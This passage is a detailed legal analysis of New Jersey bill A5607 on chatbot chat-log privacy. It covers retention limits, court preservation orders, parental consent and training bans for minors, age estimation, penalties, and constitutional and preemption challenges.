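The warrant requirement would protect users from broad searches, but it might also prevent the state from enforcing the bill, because it covers any "government entity". If the attorney general suspected a company of using chats to select ads, investigators could not get a wiretap warrant for the chats, since breaking a privacy rule is not one of the listed crimes. They would have to rely on the company's other records or on users who volunteered their own logs. If a court counts as a government entity, the rule might also prevent a judge from ordering a company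 to produce chats in a private lawsuit.

If A5607 has no warrant rule, it avoids these problems and leaves the matter to existing law, which is unsettled. The main federal statute on stored messages, from 1986, distinguishes between services that carry messages and services that store or process data for customers, and it is not obvious which category a chatbot belongs to. The two-year limit would give users some protection in any case, since a company cannot hand over a chat it no longer has.

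### How a court can stop deletion

A lawsuit against OpenAI shows that a court can override a promise to delete chats. The New York Times sued in 2023, claiming that OpenAI had infringed its copyright by training on its articles. The Times and other news organizations wanted to see how often ChatGPT reproduced their work, and they worried that people who used it to get around paywalls would delete the evidence.

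On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even where a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law might require it. The order covered ChatGPT's free and individual paid plans and much of the traffic through OpenAI's API, but not its enterprise and education plans. OpenAI objected that the order broke its commitments to people outside the case. District Judge Sidney Stein rejected the objection in June.

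OpenAI's duty to save newly deleted chats ended on 26 September 2025, but it had to keep those it had already saved. Judge Wang later ordered OpenAI to give the news organizations a sample of 20 million chats with identifying details removed, and Judge Stein upheld that order in January 2026.

An order like this would almost certainly fall under A5607's "required by law" exception. Even without that exception, a federal court's order would prevail over a state statute. So users could not be sure that a chat would be deleted after two years, and they might never find out if it was kept.

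The duty to preserve evidence can also begin before anyone files a lawsuit, because American courts expect a company to keep relevant records once it can reasonably foresee a particular dispute. Judges developed much of this duty, but it is still law, and the exception probably covers it. It is hard to say how far the duty extends for chatbot companies. A provider that faces many suits over suicides might claim that any conversation about self-harm could lead to another suit, and keep all such conversations. If courts accepted that, the two-year limit would no longer apply to the most sensitive chats. If the duty began only when someone threatened to sue, the exception would stay narrow, but more evidence would be deleted.

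### Deleted chats and late injury claims

A5607's liability rules depend on evidence of what a chatbot told someone, and the chat log is usually the best evidence. Under a two-year limit, the log would normally expire before New Jersey's deadline for filing an injury suit, even though that deadline is also two years.

Suppose the woman follows the chatbot's exercises and tears a cartilage on 10 March 2027. She could sue until 10 March 2029, but the company would have to delete the conversation by about 1 March 2029. The company would have to preserve the log if her lawyer wrote to it in 2028, but the log would already be gone if she first went to a lawyer in the last week before that deadline to sue.

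Nine days will rarely matter, but New Jersey law sometimes allows much more time. The two-year period to sue can start later if the injured person had no reasonable way to know of the injury or its cause. If a chatbot wrongly told someone in 2027 that a mole was harmless and a doctor found melanoma in 2030, the patient might have until 2032 to sue. A child usually has until two years after turning 18, so someone hurt at 13 could sue until age 20, about five years after the log would have been deleted.

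Losing the log would usually hurt the injured person more than the company, because the injured person has to prove that the chatbot caused the injury. Courts can penalize a company for destroying evidence, for instance by letting a jury assume that the evidence was unfavorable, but they would have no good reason to penalize a company for deleting a log when the law required it. The loss could also hurt the company, because under strict liability its best remaining defense might be a log in which the chatbot told the woman to stop if the exercises hurt.

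Users who knew they had a claim could protect themselves by downloading their logs. Their families may not be able to, because the official statement gives the download right to "a user" and does not mention heirs. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, found his ChatGPT conversations on his phone and quoted them at length when they sued OpenAI.

Longer retention periods reduce this problem but don't remove it. The federal version allows five years, but it gives people two years after discovering a privacy violation to sue, and they might not discover it until the log is gone. Every draft also sets only a maximum, so unless A5607's download duty requires providers to keep logs, a company worried about lawsuits could delete every chat after a week.

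The legislature could let a provider keep a log in sealed storage, for use only in legal claims, if the user asks or the provider's safety system detected a serious danger. But companies would then keep the most painful conversations the longest. Sealing logs only when the user or family asks would protect privacy better, but it would miss people who did not yet know they had been harmed.

### Retention under New Jersey and European privacy law

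The NJDPA bases its limits on the purposes a business discloses, not on a number of years. A provider that discloses "maintaining your chat history" as a purpose has a fair argument for keeping a chat until the user deletes it. A5607 would rule out that argument by setting a two-year limit.

The GDPR also ties retention to a company's purposes rather than to a fixed period, but the company must tell people how long it will keep their data or how it decides. People can demand deletion in many situations, such as after withdrawing the consent the company relied on. The company can refuse if it needs the data to bring or defend a legal claim, an exception A5607 appears to lack.

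This flexible standard suits different kinds of data, but it is hard to enforce because a regulator has to examine each company's purposes. France's data protection authority did so in 2022 when it fined the messaging service Discord €800,000, partly for keeping more than two million French accounts that nobody had used for over three years. Discord then adopted a policy of deleting accounts after two years of inactivity.

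Discord's two-year period starts when a person stops using the service. Under a rule like that, the woman could keep her question about her knee for as long as she used the chatbot. A5607 would require the company to delete it in 2029 even if she still used the chatbot.

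## Chat logs of children and teenagers

The rules described so far would protect users of any age. In the January model bill, Winters and colleagues added two more for young users. A chatbot provider could not process a minor's chat log or personal data without affirmative consent from a parent or legal guardian. It also could not train on the chats of anyone under 18, even if the user and both parents agreed.

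The training ban always applies up to age 18. For the consent rule, the model bill lets each state choose 13 or 18, and the federal version uses 18. A5607's official statement mentions neither minors nor an age, so both rules would fall under its vague item about processing "under certain circumstances". Giella writes that the bill would restrict the use of children's personal data, which suggests that the sponsors kept at least one of the rules but doesn't show which age they chose.

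| User's age | Parent's consent to use the chatbot, if the sponsors chose 13 | Parent's consent, if they chose 18 | Training on the user's chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 13 | Required | Required | Banned |
| 13 to 17 | Not required | Required | Banned |
| 18 | Not required | Not required | Unclear |
| 19 or older | Not required | Not required | Allowed with the user's own consent |

In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 64 percent of American teenagers aged 13 to 17 said they used chatbots. OpenAI and Anthropic already bar children under 13, so an age limit of 13 would change little for them. But a limit of 18 would require OpenAI to get a parent's consent for every New Jersey user it knew to be a teenager.

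The table lists 18-year-olds as "unclear" because the model bill bans training on the chats of users "under 18" and requires consent from users "over 18". Someone who turned 18 last month could be considered "over 18", but many people would use the phrase only for someone who is at least 19. Under the second reading, a company could train on an 18-year-old's chats without asking anyone. A court would probably reject that reading, since the drafters had no reason to give 18-year-olds less protection than everyone else. Changing "over 18" to "18 or older" would fix the problem. The federal version has the same flaw, and the official statement on A5607 does not show whether New Jersey's sponsors corrected it.

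The training ban also depends on whether the user "is" under 18, which seems to refer to the user's age when the company uses the chat. A company could wait until a user turns 18 and then ask to train on chats from when the user was 16 or 17. It would already have deleted anything older under A5607's two-year limit on keeping chat logs.

### Answering a child is processing

The consent rule would apply to any use of a chatbot by a child it covers, not just to what the company does with the data afterwards. A chatbot has to process a question to answer it, so a provider could not lawfully answer the child until a parent had agreed.

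Suppose a 12-year-old asks the sporting-goods shop's bot, "I'm 12, what size soccer cleats do I need?" The shop now knows the user's age and has no way to reach a parent. To comply, the bot would have to stop and send the child to a phone number or a size chart. The same rule would apply to a tutoring chatbot that a school gives its pupils, because the model bill does not let a school consent on behalf of parents.

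The rule has no exception for emergencies. If the age limit is 18 and a 15-year-old girl types that she wants to die, the provider would need a parent's consent before its software could use that message to show her a crisis line. The model bill's safety exemptions cover only training and profiling. The legislature should add an exemption here too, because a provider that followed the rule literally would not respond to a child in crisis.

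Because "processing" includes storage and deletion, the rule creates two other problems. A provider that discovers it has a child's chats without consent could not lawfully keep them or delete them. It also could not store a parent's email address to ask for consent if the address is linked to the child. No sensible court would enforce the rule that way, but a short list of permitted steps would avoid the dispute.

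The model bill doesn't specify how a provider should confirm that the person consenting is a parent, so a child could pose as their own parent by clicking a button in another browser tab. The definition of affirmative consent sets detailed conditions for the request, but it is written for users who consent for themselves.

The consent rule would give parents control over access but would not let them read the chat logs, because only the user has a right to download them. The federal CHATBOT Act would give parents much more power. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *CHATBOT Act One Pager* (2026), it would require providers to get verifiable parental consent before a minor could create an account and to offer tools for monitoring a child's use. Teenagers could have accounts outside a family plan, but with the safeguards fixed at their most protective settings. Unlike that act, which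 ties consent to opening an account, the model bill's rule would also cover a child who never signs in.

### The objection that teenagers would lose access

Many parents would consent if a provider asked them, but some would refuse, miss the email or not understand it. Their children would lose a tool that classmates use for schoolwork. A teenager might also have a good reason not to involve a parent, for example when asking a chatbot about violence at home or being gay in a hostile family.

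*Kids & Teens Safety Regulations for AI Chatbots Could Backfire*, by the digital-rights group Public Knowledge, raises a similar concern about a California bill that would have kept companion chatbots from minors unless the company could ensure the chatbots would not have harmful conversations with them. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill because it might have stopped children from using AI at all, and Public Knowledge agrees that it could have unjustly restricted their free expression. The Business Council of New York State made the same complaint about a chatbot bill there, arguing that it would "effectively ban minors" from increasingly essential tools, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*. New York's governor signed a chatbot law on child safety in October (Holt, 2026, *New York governor signs AI chatbot child safety law*).

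Supporters can reply that parents already decide whether a child may join a sports team or go on a school trip, and that a chatbot can do more damage than either. This argument is persuasive for a nine-year-old but weaker for a 17-year-old asking about calculus, and the rule would treat both the same if the sponsors chose 18. Choosing 13 could limit the harm and would still leave the training ban in place for all minors. The revised model bill by Winters and colleagues is more targeted, adding design duties for features likely to cause minors serious harm, such as compulsive use or emotional dependence. A5607's official statement lists no such duties.

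### A user who mentions eighth-grade homework

Both rules apply only if the provider knows or should know that the user is too young. The model bill bases this on "knowledge fairly implied on the basis of objective circumstances", a phrase also used in the federal law on penalties for unfair business practices. A provider could not avoid liability by never asking users their age, but it would not be liable for every child who lies convincingly.

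Suppose a user who has never stated their age types, "Help me with this eighth-grade homework on the Civil War." The user could be a pupil, but parents and teachers ask for the same help, so this one message probably proves little. Over the next month, the user writes "my teacher hates me", asks whether a 300-word essay is long enough, and mentions needing a ride from Mom. By then almost any human reader would conclude that the user is a child, and the provider should know it too.

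Eighth graders are usually 13 or 14. If A5607's consent rule covers only children under 13, the provider could keep answering them without contacting a parent, but it would still have to leave their chats out of training. If the rule covers everyone under 18, the provider would have to stop answering until a parent agreed.

A provider should not be able to defend itself by saying that no employee read the messages if its own software had labeled the account as probably a child's. A company that never built such software is harder to judge. The model bill doesn't explicitly require the software, but a court could decide that a large provider able to detect dozens of other things in chats should have noticed that the user was probably a child. A small provider would have a better excuse for not noticing.

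It is also unclear whether learning that a user is a child affects training the provider has already done. The provider might have trained on the user's first message before later ones showed that the user was a child. If the first message alone did not reveal this, the earlier training was probably lawful as long as the provider had the user's consent, but the provider could not use the message again.

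A New York State Senate bill on chatbots is easier on providers because it protects a minor only when the operator has "actual knowledge" of the user's age. The month of homework questions might not establish that knowledge, and a company would have a reason to avoid finding out. The model bill's standard mostly removes that incentive, but providers would have to guess how much evidence is too much to ignore.

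### How providers estimate age

The simplest way to check a user's age is to ask for a date of birth, which a child can easily fake. Gluck and Fryc found that several state proposals would not accept a user's own statement or a birth date alone as proof of age.

Large providers increasingly estimate age from behavior. OpenAI began using age prediction across ChatGPT's consumer plans in January 2026. The software uses signals such as how long an account has existed, when the person is active, how usage changes over time and the age the user gave. If it estimates that the user is probably under 18, ChatGPT applies stricter content settings. An adult misclassified as a minor can send a selfie to an outside verification company, Persona. Anthropic, which allows only adults to use Claude, looks for users who say they are minors and for subtler signs in chats that a user is under 18.

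Companies publish little about how often these systems fail. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2026 that OpenAI's software had at one point classified about 12 percent of minors as adults. Face-based estimates are easier for outsiders to test. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology evaluated six such systems in 2024, and the best was wrong by 3.1 years on average on a set of visa photos. Errors that large make it very hard to tell a 17-year-old from a 19-year-old. Checking government ID is more accurate, but many teenagers have no suitable ID, and a child can borrow a parent's.

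A chatbot with a million users, a tenth of them under 18, would have 100,000 minors and 900,000 adults. If its software missed 12 percent of the minors and wrongly flagged 5 percent of the adults, the company would treat 12,000 minors as adults and 45,000 adults as minors. The 5 percent rate is only illustrative.

Mistaking adults for minors does little harm under the training ban, because the company only leaves those adults' chats out of its data. It could exclude anyone who might be under 18 and still have plenty of material. Under the consent rule, the same mistake would lock 45,000 adults out until they proved their age. The training ban is therefore workable with today's imperfect tools, but a consent rule with an age limit of 18 would produce steady complaints however the company set its software.

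### Does protecting children mean checking everyone?

To identify children, a provider has to check adults as well. Critics of age checks argue that a law like this makes companies collect more sensitive data about everyone, including faces and identity documents. That data can leak, and in October 2025 Discord disclosed that hackers might have obtained photos of about 70,000 users' government IDs, submitted to appeal decisions about their age.

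Supporters could answer that the model bill doesn't require anyone to show an ID. A provider could estimate age from what it already has, such as the chats and the account's history, and ask for proof only in doubtful cases. The bill would not count estimating age as profiling. The best reply may be that a phone can store an age range that a parent entered once and tell each app only that range, such as 13 to 15. A 2025 California law requires operating systems to provide such signals from January 2027.

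These answers only partly solve the problem. A company facing penalties for what it should have known will want stronger evidence than a guess, and an adult who refuses to send a selfie may be limited to the children's version of the product. The data security and two-year retention rules would give only partial protection because the retention limit covers chat logs but not ID photos. The legislature could require providers to delete proof of age as soon as they check it.

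The U.S. House of Representatives text exempts a user's age from the processing rules, but only so that the provider can carry out its policies on harmful design features for minors. The exemption covers the age itself but not the chats, selfies or documents a company would use to work it out, and it doesn't mention using age to decide who needs a parent's consent. The January model bill has no exemption for age data, and A5607's official statement mentions none.

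### The federal children's privacy law

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 (COPPA) already requires covered services to get verifiable consent from a parent before they collect, use or disclose the personal information of a child under 13, with some exceptions. It covers commercial services aimed at children, and general services that actually know a user is under 13.

New Jersey's sponsors could borrow COPPA's solutions to several problems that the model bill leaves open. Under COPPA, a service may collect a parent's contact details to ask for consent, and may collect limited information to protect a child's safety. It must also use a method reasonably designed to make sure the person consenting is the parent, such as a credit card transaction, a video call or an ID check. In February 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the act, said it would not bring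 cases against general services for collecting data without parental consent solely to determine age, provided they delete the data promptly and meet other conditions.

The FTC amended its COPPA rule in 2025 and gave companies until April 2026 to comply with most of the changes. A service now needs separate parental consent to disclose a child's data to third parties, unless the disclosure is integral to the service. The FTC said that disclosing data to train AI is not integral. Parents can still consent to that disclosure or let a company train its own AI on the data, but the model bill would take that choice away.

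The amended rule allows a company to keep a child's data only as long as reasonably necessary for the specific purposes for which it collected the data, and never indefinitely. The company must also publish a written retention policy. In 2023, Amazon paid $25 million to settle claims that it kept children's Alexa voice recordings indefinitely and failed to honor parents' deletion requests. A provider covered by both laws would have to follow the shorter limit, so it could not keep a child's chat for A5607's full two years if it needed the chat for only a month.

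### New Jersey's own protections for minors

The NJDPA treats data collected from a known child under 13 as sensitive and requires businesses to handle it in line with COPPA. For teenagers from 13 to 16, a business needs the teenager's consent before it sells their data or uses it for targeted advertising or for profiling in certain significant decisions. This applies if the business knows the person's age or willfully disregards it, which is harder to prove than the model bill's "should know" standard.

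The NJDPA lets teenagers decide for themselves, while the model bill would require a parent's consent. The NJDPA also treats 17-year-olds as adults. These differences matter little for advertising and sales, because A5607 would probably ban both for users of all ages. The two differ more on training, since the model bill would completely ban the use of teenagers' chats and the NJDPA gives teenagers no special protection.

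Governor Sherrill signed three more children's bills in August 2026. Law360's *NJ Gov. Sherrill Signs 3 Social Media Child Safety Bills* describes them as addressing the potentially harmful effects of social media. A State of New Jersey press release on the package mentions requirements for age-appropriate design and work by the Department of Health to reduce addictive social media behavior among children. Design laws in other states often limit both the collection of minors' data and features such as autoplay, so the package may overlap with A5607. The overlap is most likely for a chatbot inside a social network, such as Meta AI on Instagram. A5607 would also cover a homework chatbot with its own app, which is not social media in the ordinary sense.

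## Penalties, lawsuits and possible legal challenges

Both the state and individual users could take a chatbot provider to court for breaking A5607's privacy rules. The official statement, which Pizarro reproduces, lists three remedies:

- a civil penalty of $5,000 for each violation, which would normally go to the state rather than to users;
- an injunction, a court order to stop the unlawful conduct, at the attorney general's request;
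- a suit in the New Jersey Superior Court by a user "harmed by a violation of certain provisions", for actual damages or $5,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus reasonable attorney fees and court costs.

The statement does not identify the "certain provisions". In the January model bill, Winters and colleagues let users sue over violations of two sections. One contains the data security program and all the chat log rules, from advertising to retention. The other requires providers to tell users that the chatbot is a machine and forbids providers to pass off its answers as those of a doctor, lawyer or other licensed professional. Only public officials could sue over a missed monthly risk check. If the sponsors kept this division, the woman with the sore knee could sue over any misuse of her chat log.

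Giella writes in Newsweek that users could sue for actual damages, fees and costs, but does not mention the $5,000 minimum. The official statement is the better authority, and Giella may have shortened the list. The minimum matters because misuse of a chat rarely costs the user any money. Without it, if the company trained on the woman's question without asking her, her actual damages would be close to zero and she would have little reason to sue.

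Some other laws offer users less than A5607 or require more proof. California's SB 243, a 2025 law on companion chatbots, lets harmed users seek at least $1,000 per violation, according to Olshan's *Looking ahead to 2026* (2025). A New Jersey law on deepfakes also has a $1,000 minimum, but Orrick notes that it applies only to "knowing or reckless" violations. The official statement on A5607 mentions no such condition, so a provider could owe as much for an honest mistake as for a deliberate violation.

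### Ten thousand users at $5,000 each

If the company trains a model on the chats of 10,000 New Jersey users without their consent, the total depends on what counts as one violation. The table is for a case where each user had 20 saved conversations and typed five messages in each.

| What counts as one violation | Violations | Total |
|---|---|---|
| The decision to train on the chats | 1 | $5,000 |
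| Each user | 10,000 | $50 million |
| Each conversation | 200,000 | $1 billion |
| Each typed message | 1,000,000 | $5 billion |

Counting violations by user fits the rule best, because the company needed one consent from each user and failed to ask for it. But under the model bill's definition, a single typed message is a chat log, so a user's lawyer could argue for the larger numbers. The company would reply that it made one decision and ran one training program. Another New Jersey bill, A2710, on AI relationship simulations, avoids this argument by making each instance of designing, marketing or making available a banned product a separate violation, according to BillTrack50. The official statement on A5607 describes no equivalent rule.

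Illinois shows what can happen when a legislature doesn't specify how to count violations. Its biometric privacy law lets people sue for at least $1,000 per violation. In 2023 the state's Supreme Court ruled that the restaurant chain White Castle had broken the law every time it scanned a worker's fingerprint without proper consent. White Castle estimated that damages for about 9,500 workers could exceed $17 billion. The court said judges could award less because the law made damages discretionary, and it invited the legislature to reconsider the law. In 2024 the legislature limited each person to one recovery.

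New Jersey could add a similar sentence before passing A5607. It has more reason to do so than Illinois had, because the official statement describes a successful user as "entitled" to the $5,000, while the model bill provides only that a court "may award" it. A judge might therefore have less room to reduce the total. The Constitution's guarantee of due process would still limit the award. In 2022 a federal appeals court told a trial judge to reconsider a $925 million award for robocalls, at $500 a call, because the total might be unconstitutionally large.

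The company could owe users damages on top of the state's penalty. If each user counted as one violation and all 10,000 sued successfully, the company would owe $100 million. Leading providers have far more than 10,000 users. For a million New Jersey users, the civil penalty alone would be $5 billion.

### Would users have to prove harm?

The private half of that total could be much smaller, because the right to sue belongs to a user "who has been harmed", according to the official statement. If only 50 of the 10,000 users could show harm, their damages would come to $250,000. The state's $50 million penalty would not change, since it depends only on the violation.

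Winters and colleagues tried to prevent this problem by declaring in their model bill that a violation of the privacy rules "constitutes an injury in fact to a user". The official statement on A5607 mentions no similar provision, but it is a short summary and could easily have left one out.

Without that clause, New Jersey's courts might look to *Spade v. Select Comfort* (2018), a case about furniture contracts. A state consumer law entitled an "aggrieved consumer" to at least $100, and buyers sued because their contracts contained unlawful terms about late deliveries. The state's Supreme Court held that buyers were "aggrieved" only if the terms had harmed them, though the harm did not have to be financial. Under that approach, a user might recover damages after learning that a contractor had read a chat about an affair, but probably not after learning that a question about converting ounces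 to grams had gone into a training set. Users could reply that a $5,000 minimum makes sense only if the legislature wanted to compensate people whose losses are hard to measure.

European courts have faced the same question under the GDPR. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that a violation alone does not entitle anyone to compensation, but that the damage does not have to reach a minimum level of seriousness.

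Companies often move large class actions from state to federal court, where the model bill's "injury in fact" clause would help users less. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the US Supreme Court held that a legislature cannot create the right to sue in federal court just by declaring something an injury. TransUnion, a credit bureau, had wrongly marked thousands of people as possible terrorists or drug traffickers, but more than 6,000 of them could not recover damages because the bureau had never sent their files to anyone. A company that used chats only inside its own training system would likewise argue that it had not sent them to anyone. But if it won, the federal court would normally send the case back to New Jersey state court rather than end it.

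A provider's terms of use may be a bigger obstacle. OpenAI's terms in 2025 required most American users to resolve disputes individually in private arbitration, and federal law generally makes courts enforce such clauses even if a state objects. The woman could still claim her $5,000, but she could not easily join 9,999 others in one lawsuit. The attorney general could still sue, having never agreed to those terms.

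### Enforcement under the NJDPA

Only the attorney general can enforce the NJDPA, which expressly gives individuals no right to sue. A violation is an unlawful practice under the state's Consumer Fraud Act, with a penalty of up to $10,000 for a first offense and up to $20,000 for later ones. These maximums are higher than A5607's penalty, which the bill's official statement describes as a fixed amount, but a court can impose much less than the maximum under the NJDPA.

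For about its first 18 months, the NJDPA also required the state to warn a business about a correctable violation and give it 30 days to fix the problem before taking action. Under the act's terms, that requirement ended in July 2026, so a business can no longer count on a warning. The official statement on A5607 mentions no correction period. Such a period would be useful for a badly designed consent screen, which a company can fix quickly, but much less useful for training, which is hard to undo.

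If the company trained on the woman's question about her knee without her consent, it could face penalties under both laws, because the NJDPA very probably treats the question as sensitive data.

The main argument for letting users sue is that one state office cannot investigate every chatbot. Illinois's biometric law produced few cases until private lawyers started bringing them, and in 2021 Facebook settled one for $650 million. The opposing argument is that lawyers will look for technical violations and demand settlements. New Jersey has some experience of this under Daniel's Law, which lets judges, police officers and some others demand that businesses stop publishing their home addresses. In 2024 a company called Atlas Data Privacy, which had taken over the claims of about 19,000 people, sued more than 100 businesses for $1,000 per violation. The official statement on A5607 does not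 address whether users could transfer their claims to a company like Atlas.

### Which users would the bill protect?

The committee left A5607's geographic scope unsettled. Under the model bill's definition, someone in Ohio who uses ChatGPT counts as a user. The model bill lets the attorney general seek damages on behalf of the state's residents, but its clause on private suits does not limit them to residents.

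A court would probably not let a man from Ohio sue under New Jersey law over a chat with a California company, because courts usually presume that a state's laws apply only within its borders. But a chat has no obvious location, because the user may be on a train in Newark, the company in San Francisco and the server in Virginia.

The legislature could protect New Jersey residents wherever they are, as the NJDPA does, or anyone who is in the state when using the chatbot. The first option would still protect the woman if she asked about her knee from a hotel in Florida. A large provider could usually identify residents from their billing addresses and usual sign-in locations. The sporting-goods shop could not tell where an anonymous visitor lives, and it would be odd for a privacy law to make it ask. The shop could instead treat every visitor as a resident, which would be a small burden if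 most of its customers are local.

### Objections from legislators and businesses

The legislators' recorded objections are too vague to test. Carol Murphy, a Democrat, voted for the bill in committee but admitted to "certain reservations". Paul Kanitra compared its supporters to cavemen who want to stamp out fire because they didn't discover it themselves. That is a complaint about regulating AI in general, and a two-year limit on storing transcripts would not stop anyone from building a better model.

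Business groups have made more concrete arguments, mostly about other bills. On the day of the committee vote, the New Jersey Business and Industry Association testified at an Assembly hearing on three separate AI proposals. Its analyst Jack Ramirez warned of heavy costs for small and medium-sized AI companies, opposed a "patchwork" of state rules, and suggested that some firms might not offer certain products in New Jersey (Seewald, 2026, *Macurdy AI bills draw warnings about costs, rapidly advancing AI models*).

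The argument about small firms is stronger against A5607 than against many privacy laws, because the model bill sets no minimum company size. If the sporting-goods shop's vendor forgot to delete old transcripts and the shop kept 300 customers' chats for a month too long, the penalty at $5,000 per customer would be $1.5 million, even though the mistake may have hurt nobody. The attorney general might never bring such a case, but the shop's owner could not rely on that. The New Jersey Legislature's *NJ A5090*, one of the bills at the same hearing, has a higher penalty of $20,000 per violation but excuses a company that "used reasonable efforts" to prevent the violation. A similar defense in A5607, at least for small providers, would answer much of this objection.

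The patchwork argument is weaker but has some merit. The Future of Privacy Forum describes the states' chatbot rules as "increasingly fragmented". But many of A5607's rules are limits, and a company can satisfy several limits at once by following the strictest. A provider that deletes chats after 18 months complies with both a two-year limit in New Jersey and a five-year limit elsewhere. Consent screens are harder to standardize because states may require different wording or set different ages for parental consent.

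Ross Barnes, an AI consultant whom Giella quotes, expects companies to "build to the strictest standard rather than run fifty versions". Supporters might welcome that, since New Jersey's rules would then protect people everywhere. Opponents could fairly object that one state's legislature should not decide how chatbot companies treat users in the other 49.

In testimony against Illinois HB5044, the internet trade association NetChoice (2026) argued that the bill's definition of a chatbot could cover a Google results page, a Spotify playlist description or a GPS direction. That bill concerns liability for injuries rather than privacy, but the phrase NetChoice criticized, about simulating "interpersonal interactions", also appears in the model bill. The GPS example is unconvincing, because "turn left in 300 feet" does not simulate a conversation. But the scope of the definition matters more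 for privacy than for injuries, because it determines whether a search company may sell an ad next to an AI answer.

NetChoice also argued that fraud and negligence laws already deal with companies that do wrong, but these laws protect privacy poorly. A company that discloses that it trains on everyone's chats has not lied to anyone, and its users have usually suffered no injury that negligence law recognizes. NetChoice's other suggestion, targeted amendments to existing consumer laws, is more promising. New Jersey could put the chat log rules into the NJDPA, so that the act's size threshold and residency test would apply to them.

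Companies may prefer to seek exemptions from such bills rather than try to defeat them. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) reports that tech companies are trying to shape state safety rules to exclude some of their key products. The Appropriations Committee can still amend A5607, and could easily add an exemption for search engines or customer-service bots. Beverly Brown Ruggia, who testified for the Consumer Federation of America, told the first committee that the state "can't rely on promises by tech CEOs".

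### Do limits on using data restrict speech?

A provider challenging the privacy rules in court would probably begin with the First Amendment's protection of free speech and with *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011). In that case, drug companies had used pharmacy records to learn which medicines each doctor prescribed, then adjusted their sales pitches. Vermont barred pharmacies from selling the records for marketing, and drug companies from using them for marketing, unless the doctor consented. Researchers and others could still use the records. The US Supreme Court struck down the law 6–3 because it singled out marketing and the companies that did it. The majority suggested that a broader privacy law, which allowed disclosure only in a few narrow situations, would be easier to defend.

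The model bill's advertising ban looks uncomfortably similar to Vermont's law. A provider could use the woman's question to answer her, to remember what she said about her knee and, with her consent, to train a model, but not to choose an ad. The ban is stricter than Vermont's in one respect, because it would apply even if she consented.

New Jersey could answer that it would be protecting people's own private words, whereas Vermont was protecting doctors' business records. Courts normally allow a limit on advertising if it directly serves a substantial public interest and does not restrict much more speech than necessary. Privacy is clearly such an interest. The state would have more trouble explaining why a provider could use a person's browsing history from other websites to choose an ad, but not the same person's question about hotels. An exception for users who consent, or a ban limited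 to sensitive topics, would make the clause easier to defend in court but would protect fewer people.

The other rules are on firmer ground:

- **Sales.** The ban applies to every buyer and every purpose, so it does not single out marketing.
- **Training.** The rule lets adults decide for themselves. In 2020 a federal judge in Maine refused to strike down a state law that made internet providers get customers' consent before using or selling their personal data, and the industry groups that had sued dropped the case two years later.
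- **Retention.** A time limit applies to a chat whatever it is about. A provider could argue that keeping information is part of speaking, but the same argument would threaten almost every data-protection law.

It is harder to predict how courts would treat the rule on outside data, because it affects what a chatbot tells people, and companies argue that a chatbot's answers are speech. The mother of a boy who had died by suicide sued Character.AI, which offers companion chatbots. In a court filing quoted in slides from George Mason University, the company argued that the First Amendment bars "attempted regulation via tort law" of such speech. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the case go ahead and was not prepared to hold, at that stage, that the chatbot's output was speech. That case concerned harmful answers rather than privacy, and New Jersey could also argue that its rule limits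 the data a company feeds into an answer, not the opinions the answer may express.

If a court struck down one rule, the others would probably survive. The model bill includes a severability clause, which keeps the rest of the law in force when a court finds part of it invalid, and a general New Jersey statute does the same.

### Interstate commerce

The Constitution also limits a state's power to burden trade between states. A law that favors local companies over outsiders is usually invalid, but A5607 would treat chatbot companies the same whether they are in New Jersey or another state. So a challenger would normally have to show that the bill's burden on trade is clearly excessive compared with its local benefits.

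In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court made it harder to challenge a state law over its effects on businesses in other states. California had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small spaces, and nearly all of the pork came from farms in other states. The court upheld the ban, even though it would force those farms to change or lose Californian customers. A chatbot company that argued New Jersey's rules would force it to redesign a national product would probably lose too. Its best chance would be against a version of A5607 that covered chats between people and companies with no connection to New Jersey. Limiting the bill to New Jersey residents would remove most of this risk.

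### Could federal law override the bill?

Congress can override, or "preempt", state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot by itself cancel a state statute, so the task force would need to persuade a judge that A5607 conflicted with the Constitution or federal law.

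Congress again considered overriding state AI laws in 2026. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). It would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" (Law360, *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*). In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

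Neither draft appears to have become law by early December 2026, and states have continued to legislate, as New York did in October.

The House draft would threaten only part of A5607. Training is a step in developing a model, so a company could argue that the consent rule and the ban on using minors' chats regulate development. New Jersey would reply that these rules regulate the use of people's conversations and leave companies free to train on anything else. The phrase "development of AI models" does not naturally cover the rules on advertising, sales and retention, which concern what a provider does with its records.

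The Senate draft could do much more damage to A5607's chat log rules, depending on how it defines a state AI law. A5607 would be an obvious target because it applies only to chatbots. The NJDPA applies to businesses of every kind, so it might not count as an AI law. Moving the chat log rules into the NJDPA could improve their chances of surviving, although Congress could write a definition broad enough to cover them there.
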